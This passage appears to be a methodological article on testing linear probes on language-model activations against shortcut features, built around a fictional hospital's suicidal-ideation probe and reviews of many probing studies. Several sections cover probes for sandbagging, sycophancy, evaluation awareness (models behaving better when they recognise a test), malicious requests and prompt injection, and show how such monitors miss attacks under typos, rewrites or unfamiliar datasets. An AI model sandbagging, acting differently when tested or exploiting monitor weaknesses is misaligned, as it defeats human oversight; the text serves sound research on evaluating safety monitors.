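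The hospital can look for pairs of real notes that are nearly identical but have opposite labels by calculating the cosine similarity between their TF-IDF lists, which is 1 when two notes use the same words in the same proportions and 0 when they share none. The hospital then counts how often the probe gives the positive note the higher score. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Such pairs are rare, so staff may have to write many of them themselves.

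Taken together, the comparisons can come out in several ways:

| Result | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Length and layout alone come close to the probe | Positive and negative notes come from different forms or clinics | Fix the collection of notes first |
| Words match the probe, and combining them adds nothing | The probe mostly repeats the vocabulary, or the test notes are too easy | Use the word classifier, or test on matched pairs and other clinics |
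| Words beat the probe, but the combination beats the words | The activations contain something the word counts lack | Consider using both |
| The probe beats the words overall but guesses on matched pairs | The probe uses vocabulary or style that the baseline missed | Strengthen the baseline |
| The probe also wins on matched pairs | The probe uses word order or context | Test it on text from elsewhere |

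### A worked case: the strength of clinical evidence

*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) uses nearly all of these comparisons to test whether a model's activations carry one concept, the strength of the evidence behind a medical claim. The dataset has 45,134 claims from six public sources, 20,611 of them graded high, moderate, low or very low. The probes used the activation at the last token of each claim in 22 models with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters. The test set had 3,093 graded claims, and the AUROC is an average over the four grades, each compared with the other three.

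| Classifier and test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.789 |
| Probe, median of 22 models | 0.718 |
| Probe within a single source | 0.599 |
| Probe on clinical topics left out of training | 0.580 |
| Probe on a grading framework left out of training | 0.520 |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 0.448 |

A classifier using only word counts scored higher than all 22 probes. The best probe, which scored 0.757, was trained on the smallest model. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the probes measure a sophisticated understanding of evidence. The probes did detect more than crude style, since they outscored a classifier based on length, hedging words and word frequency by 0.113.

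Adding activations to the word score helped in none of the 22 models, and on average the combination did worse than the words alone by 0.056. A combined classifier could give the activations no weight, so with enough data it should not do that much worse. The drop suggests overfitting. This method did not benefit from the activations, but they may still contain useful information that the words lack.

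Holding the word classifier's score fixed reduced the rank correlation between the probe's score and the grade from 0.372 to 0.114. Tayebi Arasteh reports that the remaining correlation was not significant in any model. This is puzzling, because with 3,093 claims the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.018. The remaining correlation is probably real but small, and it could still come from vocabulary that the word classifier missed.

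The matched-text test sorted up to 20,000 pairs of claims with different grades into three groups by similarity. The word classifier ordered the pairs correctly more often than the probes did in all three groups, by 8.4 percentage points for the least similar pairs, 8.9 for the middle group and 8.4 for the most similar. However, the test was meant for near-duplicates, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, on which a word classifier could do no better than chance. The collection contained almost no near-duplicates with different grades, so the one comparison that could have isolated something beyond vocabulary was not made.

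A classifier could predict many of the grades by recognising where a claim came from. Of the 513 high-grade claims, 395 were medical reversals, which are established practices that a later trial overturned. They carried the grade the practice had seemed to deserve before the reversal. Trialstreamer, a database of automatically processed trial reports, supplied 4,955 of the 5,023 very-low claims. The reversal claims had a median length of 130 words, against 22 for claims from Trialstreamer, and the reversal example that the study prints in full contains the words "This is a reversal of".

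Averaging AUROC across the four grades makes this worse, because the test set had only 77 high-grade claims, yet they determine a quarter of the overall figure. If a probe with an average of 0.718 separated those 77 perfectly, its AUROC on the other three grades would average 0.624, not far from the 0.599 within a single source.

The results on held-out topics fit the same explanation. Scores ranged from 0.387 for excessive alcohol use, worse than guessing, to a perfect 1.00 for cardiovascular disease. Tayebi Arasteh attributes the high scores to topics whose claims happened to come from one source with its own pattern of grades. A cleaner test trained probes on two of the three grading systems and tested them on the third. They scored 0.520, slightly below the 0.531 obtained with shuffled labels.

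The labels limit what the study can show about the models. Trialstreamer supplied 96% of the graded claims, and their grades came from an automated estimate of each trial's risk of bias. The best quarter were graded moderate, the middle half low and the worst quarter very low. But each claim is only a short extract from the findings. One example says that polished surfaces were insignificantly rougher than glazed ones, and no expert could tell from that sentence how well the researchers ran the trial. The study is strong evidence that these probes rely mostly on vocabulary, but much weaker evidence that language models do not represent the strength of evidence at all.

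Tayebi Arasteh also trained probes to separate weak claims (those graded low or very low) from the rest, and their median AUROC was 0.692. Vocabulary is enough for this as long as new claims come from the same mix of sources, because certain words go with weak grades in that mix. A classifier that saw only the words did about as well. The probes' median accuracy was 70.6%, but flagging every claim would have been right 72.9% of the time, since 2,255 of the 3,093 test claims were weak. The probes' ranking could still help a reviewer decide which claims to read first, unlike the models' own answers, which were no better than chance when the models were asked to grade the claims.

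### Removing the text that gives the answer away

An alternative to training a rival classifier is to delete the words that give the concept away and measure how well the probe still works. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* did this for sycophancy, bias and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) in language models. Filtering out the telltale text, which included the instructions given to the model and its written reasoning, lowered the AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38, depending on the setting.

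The researchers also trained models to show a behaviour without ever mentioning it. On these models, the probes scored 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 on unfiltered text from ordinary tests. For sandbagging, the score fell from 0.89 to 0.51, which is about chance.

This is a serious problem for anyone trying to catch a model that hides its intentions, since such a model may leave no telltale text. The hospital's case is different because its probe is meant to detect something the note states. If staff delete "SI x 2 wks" from a positive note and nothing else in it mentions suicidal thoughts, the score should fall. A probe that still flags the note is probably responding to something else, such as the crisis form.

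### Shuffled labels and control tasks

Papers on probes often also report a shuffled-label test. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a typical version, which randomly reassigns the training labels, keeps the activations and test labels unchanged, and retrains the probe. If the new probe scores near chance, the original score depended on a real link between activations and labels.

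Comparing a classifier's score with scores from shuffled labels is useful when data are scarce. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) includes a classifier that separated two forms of dementia using brain recordings, with an AUROC of 0.670. The average with shuffled labels was 0.517, but the scores varied so much that about one shuffled run in ten would do as well as the real one, so the 0.670 might have been luck.

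Passing the test does not rule out spurious features. In the two-coordinate example, nine-tenths of the gap between the classes came from the form. Shuffling the labels breaks their link to both the concept and the form, so the retrained probe performs at chance, and the original passes even though it relies mostly on the form. *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) describes the test as assessing whether a classifier has found a real class structure in the data, and a difference in form between the classes counts as one.

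Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, concluded too much from a shuffled-label test. Their probes separated correct from incorrect answers to medical questions, and with shuffled labels the AUROC fell to 0.488. They took this as confirmation that the signal was "correctness-driven rather than spurious activation structure". But the same probes lost 0.21 in AUROC on questions from a different exam, and Mishra and colleagues themselves conclude from that result that the signal depends partly on how a dataset is built.

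A classifier that sees only the words is a far more demanding baseline than shuffled labels. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe sorted text into ten emotions with 63.6% accuracy. That was 53 points above the shuffled-label baseline (10.6%) but only 9 points above a classifier that used word counts (54.6%).

Control tasks address a different worry, that a flexible probe may memorise its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that label each word in a sentence with its part of speech. For the control task they gave every distinct word a random label and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might always be a verb. No language model could have learned these labels, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The difference between accuracy on the real task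 and on the control task is the probe's selectivity:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network gained 0.1 points on the real task and far more on the meaningless control task. This is a good argument for linear probes, although the control task has critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a simple lookup table, with nothing to learn, would do very well on it.

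The hospital could adapt the idea by giving each nurse a random label and applying it to all of that nurse's notes. It would then train a probe on some of the notes and test it on others by the same nurses. A high score would mean that a probe can easily recognise the author from the activations, so each nurse's notes should all go in either the training set or the test set. But high selectivity does little to rule out a probe that relies on the crisis form, because hundreds of positive notes share this single feature and a probe can learn it without memorising anything.

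### Probes trained on the wrong thing

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) deliberately trained probes on the wrong images. They used an image-recognition network and 148 concepts such as "car" and "horse". For each concept, they trained an ordinary probe and collected its false positives, such as scenes without a horse that the "horse" probe had flagged. They then trained a second probe with these false positives as its positive examples. Although none of its training images contained the concept, the second probe detected it with an average accuracy of 74%, against 81% for the ordinary probe. The two probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62.

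Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from spurious features such as the road around a car. Some of the overlap may not be spurious, since a probe can misclassify an image because the network itself represents something horse-like in it. Either way, 81% accuracy is much weaker evidence that a probe has found the concept when a probe trained without examples of it reaches 74%. The hospital could run the same check by training a second probe on wrongly flagged notes, such as denials and bereavements, and testing it on real positives.

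### When the words are the evidence

Some word-based signals are legitimate evidence. Nurses record suicidal thoughts in words, so a classifier can reasonably give "suicidal" a large weight. In their own field, Voznyuk and Grabovoy similarly treat line breaks left over from file conversion as spurious, but real differences in style between human and machine prose as fair evidence. As with the Baker Act terms from Florida, it matters whether a word would still go with the label elsewhere. This is probably true of "suicidal", but it is not true of the name of the crisis team's duty psychiatrist.

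A tie with the word classifier does not prove that the model lacks the concept. The probe and the word classifier may both have reached the limit set by labelling errors, or the test notes may contain too few cases in which the words suggest one label and the meaning another. How common such cases are depends on the concept. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, classifiers based on word counts scored 0.90 to 0.98 on toxic text and on prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, but did less well on sentiment, where a negative word can be part of praise, as in "not bad".

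A probe and a word classifier that score equally well on text like their training data may still differ on other text. Word counts did well on the generated messages used to train the high-stakes probes, but when McKenzie and colleagues trained their best word classifier on those messages and tested it on the other datasets, it did significantly worse than the attention probe. Like a keyword search, a word classifier can miss a patient who says they "would rather not wake up". A probe might do better because the language model was trained on text that expresses the same thought in many ways, but the hospital would have to test that.

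If the probe and the word-only classifier still tie on matched pairs and on notes from another clinic, the word-only classifier is the sensible choice because it needs less computation. In *Is a 9B Decision Foundation Model Needed for Symptom-to-Disease Classification?* (2026), linear classifiers on word counts identified the disease from a short description of symptoms with 98.75% accuracy. They took less than a millisecond per record on an ordinary processor and outperformed a fine-tuned model with nine billion parameters. A probe adds little computation only where a language model already reads every note. A hospital that would have to run a language model just to obtain the activations needs a measurable gain to justify it.

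## Rewriting text to separate the concept from its format

Two real notes usually differ in several ways. A crisis note and a routine note, for example, differ in form, author, length and usually diagnosis, so a gap between their scores could have many causes. The fictional hospital can change one thing at a time by rewriting notes.

Hospital staff can test the probe with two kinds of rewrite. The first changes only the format, such as moving a note's contents from the crisis form to the routine form, and the probe's score should stay the same. The second changes the concept within the same format, such as turning a report of suicidal thoughts into a denial, and the score should drop. The hospital needs both tests because a probe that gave every note the same score would pass the first, and a probe that reacted to any edit might pass the second.

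Combining the two changes gives four versions of each note, as in this invented set:

| | Crisis form | Routine form |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | "RISK: Reports SI, denies hearing voices. SAFETY PLANNING: Sister staying tonight." | "Seen for follow-up. Reports SI, denies hearing voices. Sister staying tonight." |
| No suicidal thoughts | "RISK: Reports hearing voices, denies SI. SAFETY PLANNING: Sister staying tonight." | "Seen for follow-up. Reports hearing voices, denies SI. Sister staying tonight." |

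Like the matched pairs for the word-only baseline, the two notes in each column use the same words.

The two-coordinate probe from the worked example, which relied mostly on the form, would give these average scores:

| | Crisis form | Routine form |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | 10 | 1 |
| No suicidal thoughts | 9 | 0 |

Changing the concept moves the score by 1, and changing the form moves it by 9. With the threshold at 5, the probe flags both crisis notes and neither routine note. A probe that used only the concept coordinate would give both notes in the top row a score of 1 and both in the bottom row a score of 0.

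In a real model, the two effects may not simply add. A denial might lower the score a lot on the routine form and hardly at all under the heading "RISK". The hospital should look at each row and column separately. It should also count how many notes cross the threshold, since the average change can be small even when a few notes change a lot.

### Checking the rewrites

A language model will probably do most of the rewriting, and it will make mistakes. Clinicians should label a sample of the rewrites mixed in with untouched notes, without knowing which are which. If a note's label changes after a rewrite that was supposed to change only the format, the rewrite is faulty, and the probe's score on it is weak evidence of whether the probe works.

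Rewriting requires a separate check that the surface stayed the same. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, built 450 pairs of requests to a chatbot, each with one harmful and one legitimate request on the same topic, and reviewed every pair by hand. A language model then assessed the pairs without seeing the labels. Its judgments matched Schwarz's for 94.2% of the individual requests, but it rated only 72% of the pairs as framing the two requests in the same way.

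Rewriting can also add clues to the label. When Schwarz trained a word-only classifier on some of the 70 main pairs and tested it on the others, it reached an AUROC of 0.955, so the harmful and legitimate versions differed consistently in vocabulary. Some difference is unavoidable because the two versions request different things, but a probe that does well on these pairs may be using the same vocabulary.

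A leak can also make a probe look better than it is. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) used a language model to rewrite ordinary chatbot requests as exam-style questions, to see whether a probe would mislabel them as tests. Some of the rewrites included the answer, which hid many of the probe's errors. It mislabeled 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests before Devbunova removed the answers, and 94% to 95% afterward.

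If a nurse wrote the crisis version and a language model wrote the routine version, the two differ in the writer's style as well as in form. The hospital can avoid this by having the language model write all four versions, including the one that stays on its original form. Length can also differ between formats. In Devbunova's data, the median length was 248 characters for benchmark questions and 113 for chatbot requests, so Devbunova selected chatbot requests to match the benchmark's distribution of lengths before training.

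Some texts have no good rewrite, so the test leaves them out. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) replaced words with synonyms and found that AUROC fell by only 0.007, where a fall of up to 0.15 would have been acceptable. But only 820 of the 4,000 items had suitable rewrites, and those may have been the easy ones. Synonyms also don't change the layout, so passing this test is not evidence that a probe is unaffected by format.

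### Harmless requests in the style of harmful ones

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) applied rewrite tests to probes that detect malicious requests. They trained each probe on one set of malicious requests and one set of benign ones, using the last layer's activation at the last token. On held-out requests from the same two sets, accuracy was above 98% for every combination they tried.

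The probes' accuracy fell sharply on malicious requests from other datasets. The team trained probes for seven models on benign requests from Alpaca, a collection of instructions for chatbots, and malicious requests from one of two other collections. The probes correctly classified 79% to 95% of the requests in Dolly, a collection similar to Alpaca, as benign. But they detected at most 31% of the malicious requests in HarmBench and 43% of those in AdvBench, and some detected almost none.

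On familiar data, a classifier that counted only words and short phrases was almost as accurate as the probes, scoring 84% to 100% and usually above 95%. As with the clinical-evidence probes, this made it plausible that the probes were using vocabulary or phrasing, but could not show that they were.

Wang and colleagues therefore asked GPT-4o to replace the dangerous words in each malicious request with harmless ones, keeping the grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that detects harm should pass all of these cleaned requests. The team then had GPT-4o paraphrase the cleaned requests, keeping the harmless meaning but changing the phrasing. For Llama-3.1-8B, with Alpaca as the benign training data, the probes' accuracy was:

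| Requests | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original test data | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Cleaned | 20.6% | 21.0% |
| Cleaned and paraphrased | 96.0% | 98.0% |

The probes wrongly flagged about four-fifths of the cleaned requests but almost none of the paraphrased ones. The other models showed the same pattern. Probes using an earlier layer still performed much worse on unfamiliar data. Other types of classifier did no better on the cleaned requests.

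In a final test, the probes flagged 40% to 80% of a set of safe prompts that contain alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned "instructional patterns" and trigger words rather than harmfulness.

### Lost ranking or a misplaced threshold

These results are a serious warning, but they support a narrower conclusion than the one Wang and colleagues draw. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only malicious requests, so accuracy on them is the probe's sensitivity at its old threshold. Sensitivity could fall because the probe no longer ranks malicious requests above benign ones, or because all unfamiliar text scores lower, which makes the old threshold too high.

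Putting two of the datasets together narrows things down a little. One of the Llama-3.1-8B probes flagged 41.7% of AdvBench and 14% of Dolly. If t is the sensitivity at some threshold and f the false positive rate, the AUROC must lie between

t(1 − f) and 1 − f(1 − t),

which in this case means between 0.36 and 0.92. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of the same width, it would be about 0.73. The probe therefore ranked these requests less well than familiar ones, but the published figures leave open whether it ranked them fairly well or worse than chance.

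The cleaned sets have the opposite limitation, because they contain only harmless text. Wang and colleagues do not report how often an original request scored higher than its cleaned copy. If the original scored higher in nearly every pair, such as a request with "bomb" and its copy with "bread", the probe would be responding to harm after all, but its threshold would be too low for text in this style.

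Instructional patterns are also a problematic explanation, because Alpaca consists of instructions and the probes could not have separated the training classes just by recognising an instruction. The prompt for GPT-4o's paraphrases also included an instruction to keep the "instructional nature" of the text. The paraphrasing must have removed something narrower, perhaps the stock phrases of one dataset.

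Many of the cleaned requests may also have been near-copies of the training data. Wang and colleagues used at most 500 requests from each dataset and held out a fifth, which leaves about 100 from AdvBench. An accuracy of 20.6% is impossible with 100 requests, so the cleaned set must have been larger. It probably included requests that the probe had learned to classify as malicious, with a few words changed. This makes the test harsh, because few requests in real use will resemble a training example so closely.

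These probes tended to classify unfamiliar text as benign even when it was malicious. Paraphrased requests no longer resemble the training examples, so this tendency could partly explain the recovery after paraphrasing (96.0%). To test this, the team would have needed to paraphrase the harmful originals in the same way and check whether the probe still flagged them.

Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models directly whether requests were malicious, and the models were right 96.5% to 100% of the time. The researchers take this to mean that the models understand harmfulness but the probes fail to use that understanding. This may well be true, but they asked the models only about the original requests, not about the cleaned requests or the safe prompts with alarming words, which were the tests the probes failed.

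Schwarz's pairs fill part of this gap, because they contain both harmful and legitimate requests. For five models, Schwarz trained difference-of-means probes on requests from AdvBench and Alpaca and set each threshold to catch about 95% of harmful requests. The probes then had to deal with the 70 main pairs:

| Measure | Range over five models |
|---|---|
| AUROC on ordinary test data | 0.996–0.999 |
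| AUROC on the pairs | 0.701–0.860 |
| Harmful requests flagged at the old threshold | 94%–100% |
| Legitimate requests flagged at the old threshold | 69%–99% |
| Average of the two error rates after refitting the threshold | 23%–33% |
| Pairs in which the harmful request scored higher | 83%–93% |

Both explanations were partly right. The old threshold was badly placed for these requests, but refitting it on other pairs still left a large error, so the probes had also lost some of their ability to rank. They still often ordered the two requests in a pair correctly. Word-only classifiers trained on the same AdvBench and Alpaca requests reached an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.57 on the pairs, so the probes had evidently learned something that transferred better than vocabulary.

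Schwarz also tested the probes on 250 of the safe prompts with alarming words from the collection that Wang and colleagues used. The probes flagged at most three. The two groups used different layers, thresholds and ways of combining tokens, so the 40% to 80% that Wang and colleagues found does not apply to all probes. More worryingly, someone who had relied on this popular collection would have approved probes that flagged most of the legitimate requests in the pairs. The hospital should therefore draw its own alarming but negative notes from the denials, histories and bereavements that its clinicians record.

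### Probes for "this is a test"

A similar dispute concerns evaluation awareness, a language model's ability to tell a test from real use. Safety researchers worry about it because a model that recognises a safety test might behave better during the test than afterwards.

In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) looked for evaluation awareness in Llama-3.3-70B. They gave the model questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM eval process?" and subtracted its activations for one answer from those for the other. This probe separated test-like from deployment-like prompts with an AUROC of 0.816, though the team had picked the layer using the same data. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.584, and the number of special characters gave 0.598.

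The probe also generalised to prompts from real benchmarks and real users. When the team applied it to existing safety tests for deception, it classified between 37% and 100% of the prompts as tests, depending on the dataset. But it also misclassified some real users' maths questions as tests because they resembled benchmark problems. Length and special characters are crude measures of format, so outperforming them does not show that the probe ignored format.

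Devbunova separated format from context with the same kind of two-by-two design as the hospital's notes, using Llama-3.1-8B. One probe learned from the usual contrast, benchmark questions against ordinary chatbot requests. A second probe learned from all four kinds of prompt, so that format no longer predicted the label. This is paired training. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe called tests:

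| Prompts | Intended label | Usual training | Paired training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines of dialogues from a reasoning benchmark | Test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Chatbot requests | Real use | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chatbot requests rewritten as benchmark questions | Real use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe relied on format rather than tone. When Devbunova rewrote the chatbot requests in a formal academic tone but kept their structure, the probe classified almost none of them as tests.

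One can still object to the labels, because a four-option multiple-choice question looks like a test to most people, regardless of who first asked it. A model that represents "this is a test" might reasonably apply that concept to it, in which case the rewrite changed the concept as well as the format. This is less of a problem for clinical notes, because moving a note to another form does not change what the patient told the nurse.

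The success of paired training is harder to interpret. Devbunova tested the second probe on held-out prompts from the same four datasets it was trained on. Both real-use sets came from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and both test sets came from elsewhere. A probe could therefore do well by recognising text from ShareGPT.

The 100% score on dialogue openings seems more likely to come from recognising the collection than from detecting a test context. Devbunova used only the first turn of each dialogue, and a person reading one such line would have little reason to think it was part of a test.

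*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial check. The team trained probes on separate contrasting prompts, following the method of Nguyen and colleagues, and tested them on Devbunova's four datasets. For ten Gemma models, the AUROC was 0.63 to 0.75 at the best layer and 0.46 to 0.60 on average across layers. The best-layer figures are somewhat inflated because the team picked each layer by its test score. These probes had no paired training, so the result doesn't refute Devbunova's method. It does suggest that probes trained on other data find only a modest signal once format and context vary independently.

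Nayan and colleagues conclude more optimistically from another experiment that the model's representation of evaluation does not depend on format. They trained a probe on one model's activations for the original prompts and tested it on rewritten ones, where its AUROC stayed at 0.98 or higher even as the model's own answers got worse. However, each rewrite they list adds the same text to every prompt. One adds instructions to answer in a fixed layout, and two others tell the model it is being tested. Adding the same text to both classes preserves the original differences between them, including those in format.

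The results for the prompts that mention testing arguably support the opposite conclusion. With that addition, every prompt describes a test, so a probe for "this is a test" should give all of them high scores and separate them less well. This probe separated them about as well as before (0.991, compared with 0.996), which suggests that it was responding to something else in the questions.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used a cleaner training contrast: 16 pairs of prompts that told the model it was talking either to a real user or to an AI evaluator. In all six models, the best layer reached an AUROC above 0.7, but several layers did worse than chance. Their test prompts came from two sources, real conversations and a benchmark for honesty, so format could still account for some of the separation. The evidence that models represent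 being tested is suggestive, but none of these studies has cleanly separated that representation from the format of a test.

### Paired training in a new setting

Better evidence for paired training comes from research on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) trained probes to detect these attacks in simulated banking, office, Slack and travel applications.

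In the usual training data, attacks differ from harmless text in where they occur in the conversation and how much text the agent has just read. For each attack in one common format, Kale and Vishwanath added a clean twin, the same moment in the same task without the injected text. They also added look-alikes, which keep the attack's formatting but contain a harmless notice.

The new data and a better classifier together cut false alarms on clean twins from 80% to 17% in applications the probes had trained on. In applications new to the probes, false alarms fell from 70% to 6%. The better classifier alone cut the rates to 59% and 39%, respectively. These are medians over six models.

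The new applications shared no tools, data or tasks with the training set, so the probes could not have succeeded just by recognising their sources. Devbunova's paired probe was not tested this way. For some models, however, the paired probes also missed more attacks in new applications. This makes their low false alarm rate less impressive, because a probe that flags less of everything will also raise fewer false alarms.

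Each kind of pair mostly reduced false alarms on its own kind of text. For a single classifier in familiar applications, adding clean twins cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22% but left those on look-alikes at 89%. Adding look-alikes instead cut false alarms on look-alikes from 96% to 12%.

Similarly, the hospital should expect training on pairs that differ only in the form to teach its probe to ignore the form. This training may do little to stop the probe relying on a nurse's habitual phrases or a heading that only one clinic uses. The hospital should also test the probe on notes from a clinic that contributed nothing to the pairs. Otherwise it can't rule out that the probe learned to recognise the four kinds of rewrite.

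### Typing errors and abbreviations

Clinical notes also vary in ways that nobody designs. Nurses type quickly, skip punctuation and abbreviate, and none of this should affect the score.

*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) measured how ordinary typing errors affect a probe for malicious prompts. The study made about three small changes to each message, such as hitting a neighbouring key, capitalising the wrong letter or dropping the final full stop. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.9925, but at a 1% false positive rate, sensitivity fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, so the probe missed about one malicious prompt in seven. A hospital that checked only AUROC would overlook a drop like this.

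The damage was so large because the probe read the activation at a single token at the end of the message, and most of the errors were near that token. A typing error changes the activation sharply at the mistyped token, but the effect falls below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. Probes that combined information from the whole message lost at most half a percentage point of sensitivity. But with errors in every second word, they lost between 4 and 17 points, depending on how they combined the tokens.

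A probe that reads only the end of a note could therefore misclassify "SI x 2 wks, no plna" because of a typo that a colleague would hardly notice. David and colleagues did not test abbreviations, which are much more common than typos in clinical notes and change more of the text. "SI" and "suicidal ideation" share no words, and "SI" can also mean, for example, the sacroiliac joint. The hospital can test this with little effort by expanding the abbreviations in a few hundred labelled notes and counting how many notes' scores cross the threshold.

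## Holding out whole datasets

Rewriting a note tests only the surface features that someone thought to change, so it won't show whether the probe depends on a difference between clinics' writing that nobody has noticed. Training the probe without one source of text and then testing it on that source covers all the differences together, including the unnoticed ones.

A random split can't do this. If the fictional hospital sets aside a random fifth of its notes, both parts will have the same forms, authors and stock phrases. A larger random test set would only give a more precise estimate of the two-coordinate probe's misleading 0.99. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) object to the common practice of calling the two parts of a random split independent. The parts share no patients, but they come from the same source.

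### The procedure

A leave-one-dataset-out test trains on all datasets but one and tests on the one left out, for each in turn. The hospital could treat each clinic's notes as a dataset and proceed as follows:

1. Group the notes by source. Merge groups that are nearly the same, such as two clinics that share nurses and a form, and keep all of a patient's notes in one group.
2. Leave out one group and train a probe on the others, choosing the layer and threshold again without looking at the group left out.
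3. Score the group left out, and record the AUROC, sensitivity and false positive rate.
4. Put that group back, leave out the next, and work through the whole list.
5. Report the result for every group as well as the average, then train the final probe on all the groups.

With five groups, this produces five probes for testing and a sixth, trained on all the groups, for use. *An Electronic Medical Record–Based Prognostic Model for Inpatient Falls* uses the same layout with data from five hospitals. The procedure tests the method of building probes, so the final probe still needs its own test. This is one reason for the hospital to keep its reserved domain notes out of all five groups.

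### Hospitals, note types and record systems

Clinical researchers call the same procedure internal-external cross-validation, and they usually hold out hospitals or regions. Collins and colleagues give the example of a model built on data from 74,944 people in nine UK regions to predict which COVID-19 patients will deteriorate. Its AUROC stayed between 0.75 and 0.77 as each region was left out in turn.

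Other models generalise less well. In *Pathogen prevalence, feature composition and cross-centre generalisability of machine learning diagnostic models*, the average AUROC for identifying the cause of a respiratory infection fell from 0.770 in ordinary internal testing to 0.684 on hospitals left out of training. The seven hospitals were all in one Chinese province and shared a surveillance protocol and laboratory workflow, so the models might well have done worse at a hospital elsewhere.

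The closest clinical case to the hospital's probe is *Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection*, which used a word-based classifier on emergency triage notes. The researchers trained it at a Melbourne hospital, then compared its results on a random test set from there with its results on notes from a hospital 150 km outside the city. The AUROC was 0.99 at both hospitals. But sensitivity fell from 79% to 73%, and the share of flags that were correct fell from 79% to 71%, even though self-harm was slightly more common at the second hospital. Negative notes outnumbered positive ones by nearly 60 to 1 there, so a small rise in the false positive rate, from about 0.3% to 0.5% based on the published figures, produced many more false alarms.

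The best unit to leave out depends on the change the hospital expects. It should leave out clinics if it plans to extend the probe to another clinic, or note types if it plans to move from nurses' notes to discharge letters. Record systems matter too. At the second Australian hospital, the vocabulary of the notes suddenly became more like Melbourne's around April 2019, when staff began using a new system.

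These units often overlap. *Development and assessment of a natural language processing model* tested software that finds patients with unstable housing in three American health systems. Sensitivity ranged from 68% to 96% and specificity from 69% to 100%. Two of the health systems supplied almost all their note types and the third supplied only some, so it is hard to tell how much of the variation came from the note types. The hospital could run the test twice, once by clinic and once by note type.

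### Fomin's test of malicious-prompt probes

The most detailed test of this kind on activation probes is Fomin's study of 18 public datasets, which contain about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include direct harmful requests, attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules or extract a password, and instructions hidden in emails or software tool output. The benign prompts are mostly office emails and ordinary chatbot requests. Merging two of the datasets left 17 to hold out.

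The main probe was a logistic regression on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, at the last token of the user's message. In ordinary cross-validation, which leaves out a random fifth of the prompts at a time, its AUROC was 0.996. With whole datasets left out it was 0.912. The share of malicious–benign pairs in the wrong order thus rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Three other models also lost accuracy (the gap counts AUROC on a scale of 0 to 100):

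| Model | Random fifth left out | Whole dataset left out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

Fomin picked the layer for the Gemma and Qwen models by its accuracy on the left-out datasets, so those three results are probably a little too good.

An average of 0.912 would be tolerable for many purposes if every dataset came out near it. They didn't. With the threshold at 0.5, the Llama probe gave these results on datasets it had not trained on:

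| Dataset left out | Contents | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Attacks hidden in tool output | 98.9% |
| AdvBench | Harmful requests | 90.8% |
| LLMail | Attacks hidden in emails | 71.4% |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 42.8% |
| Enron | Benign office emails | 17.4% |
| Dolly | Benign instructions | 0.4% |

The probe caught nine in ten of the harmful requests in AdvBench but fewer than half of those in HarmBench. A developer could not have predicted these rates from the type of attack, or from another model's results, since the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none of the InjecAgent attacks. Tuning did not fix the problem either, because reading the activation a few tokens later, at the end of the formatted prompt, raised detection on HarmBench to 65% but lowered it on LLMail to 29%.

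Six of the datasets have official test sets, which allow a direct comparison between new text from a familiar dataset and text from an unfamiliar one. Accuracy was between 1.2 and 25.4 points lower on text from an unfamiliar dataset. The average drop was 12.5 points on five datasets with a reasonable mix of both labels.

The true gap may be larger. An audit found that 10.5% of the prompts had exact copies in other datasets, and all of these were benign. Fomin writes that holding out whole datasets eliminates this leak, but it can't, because the copy in the other dataset is still in the training data. Removing the copies would probably make the results on benign datasets somewhat worse.

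### Naming the dataset

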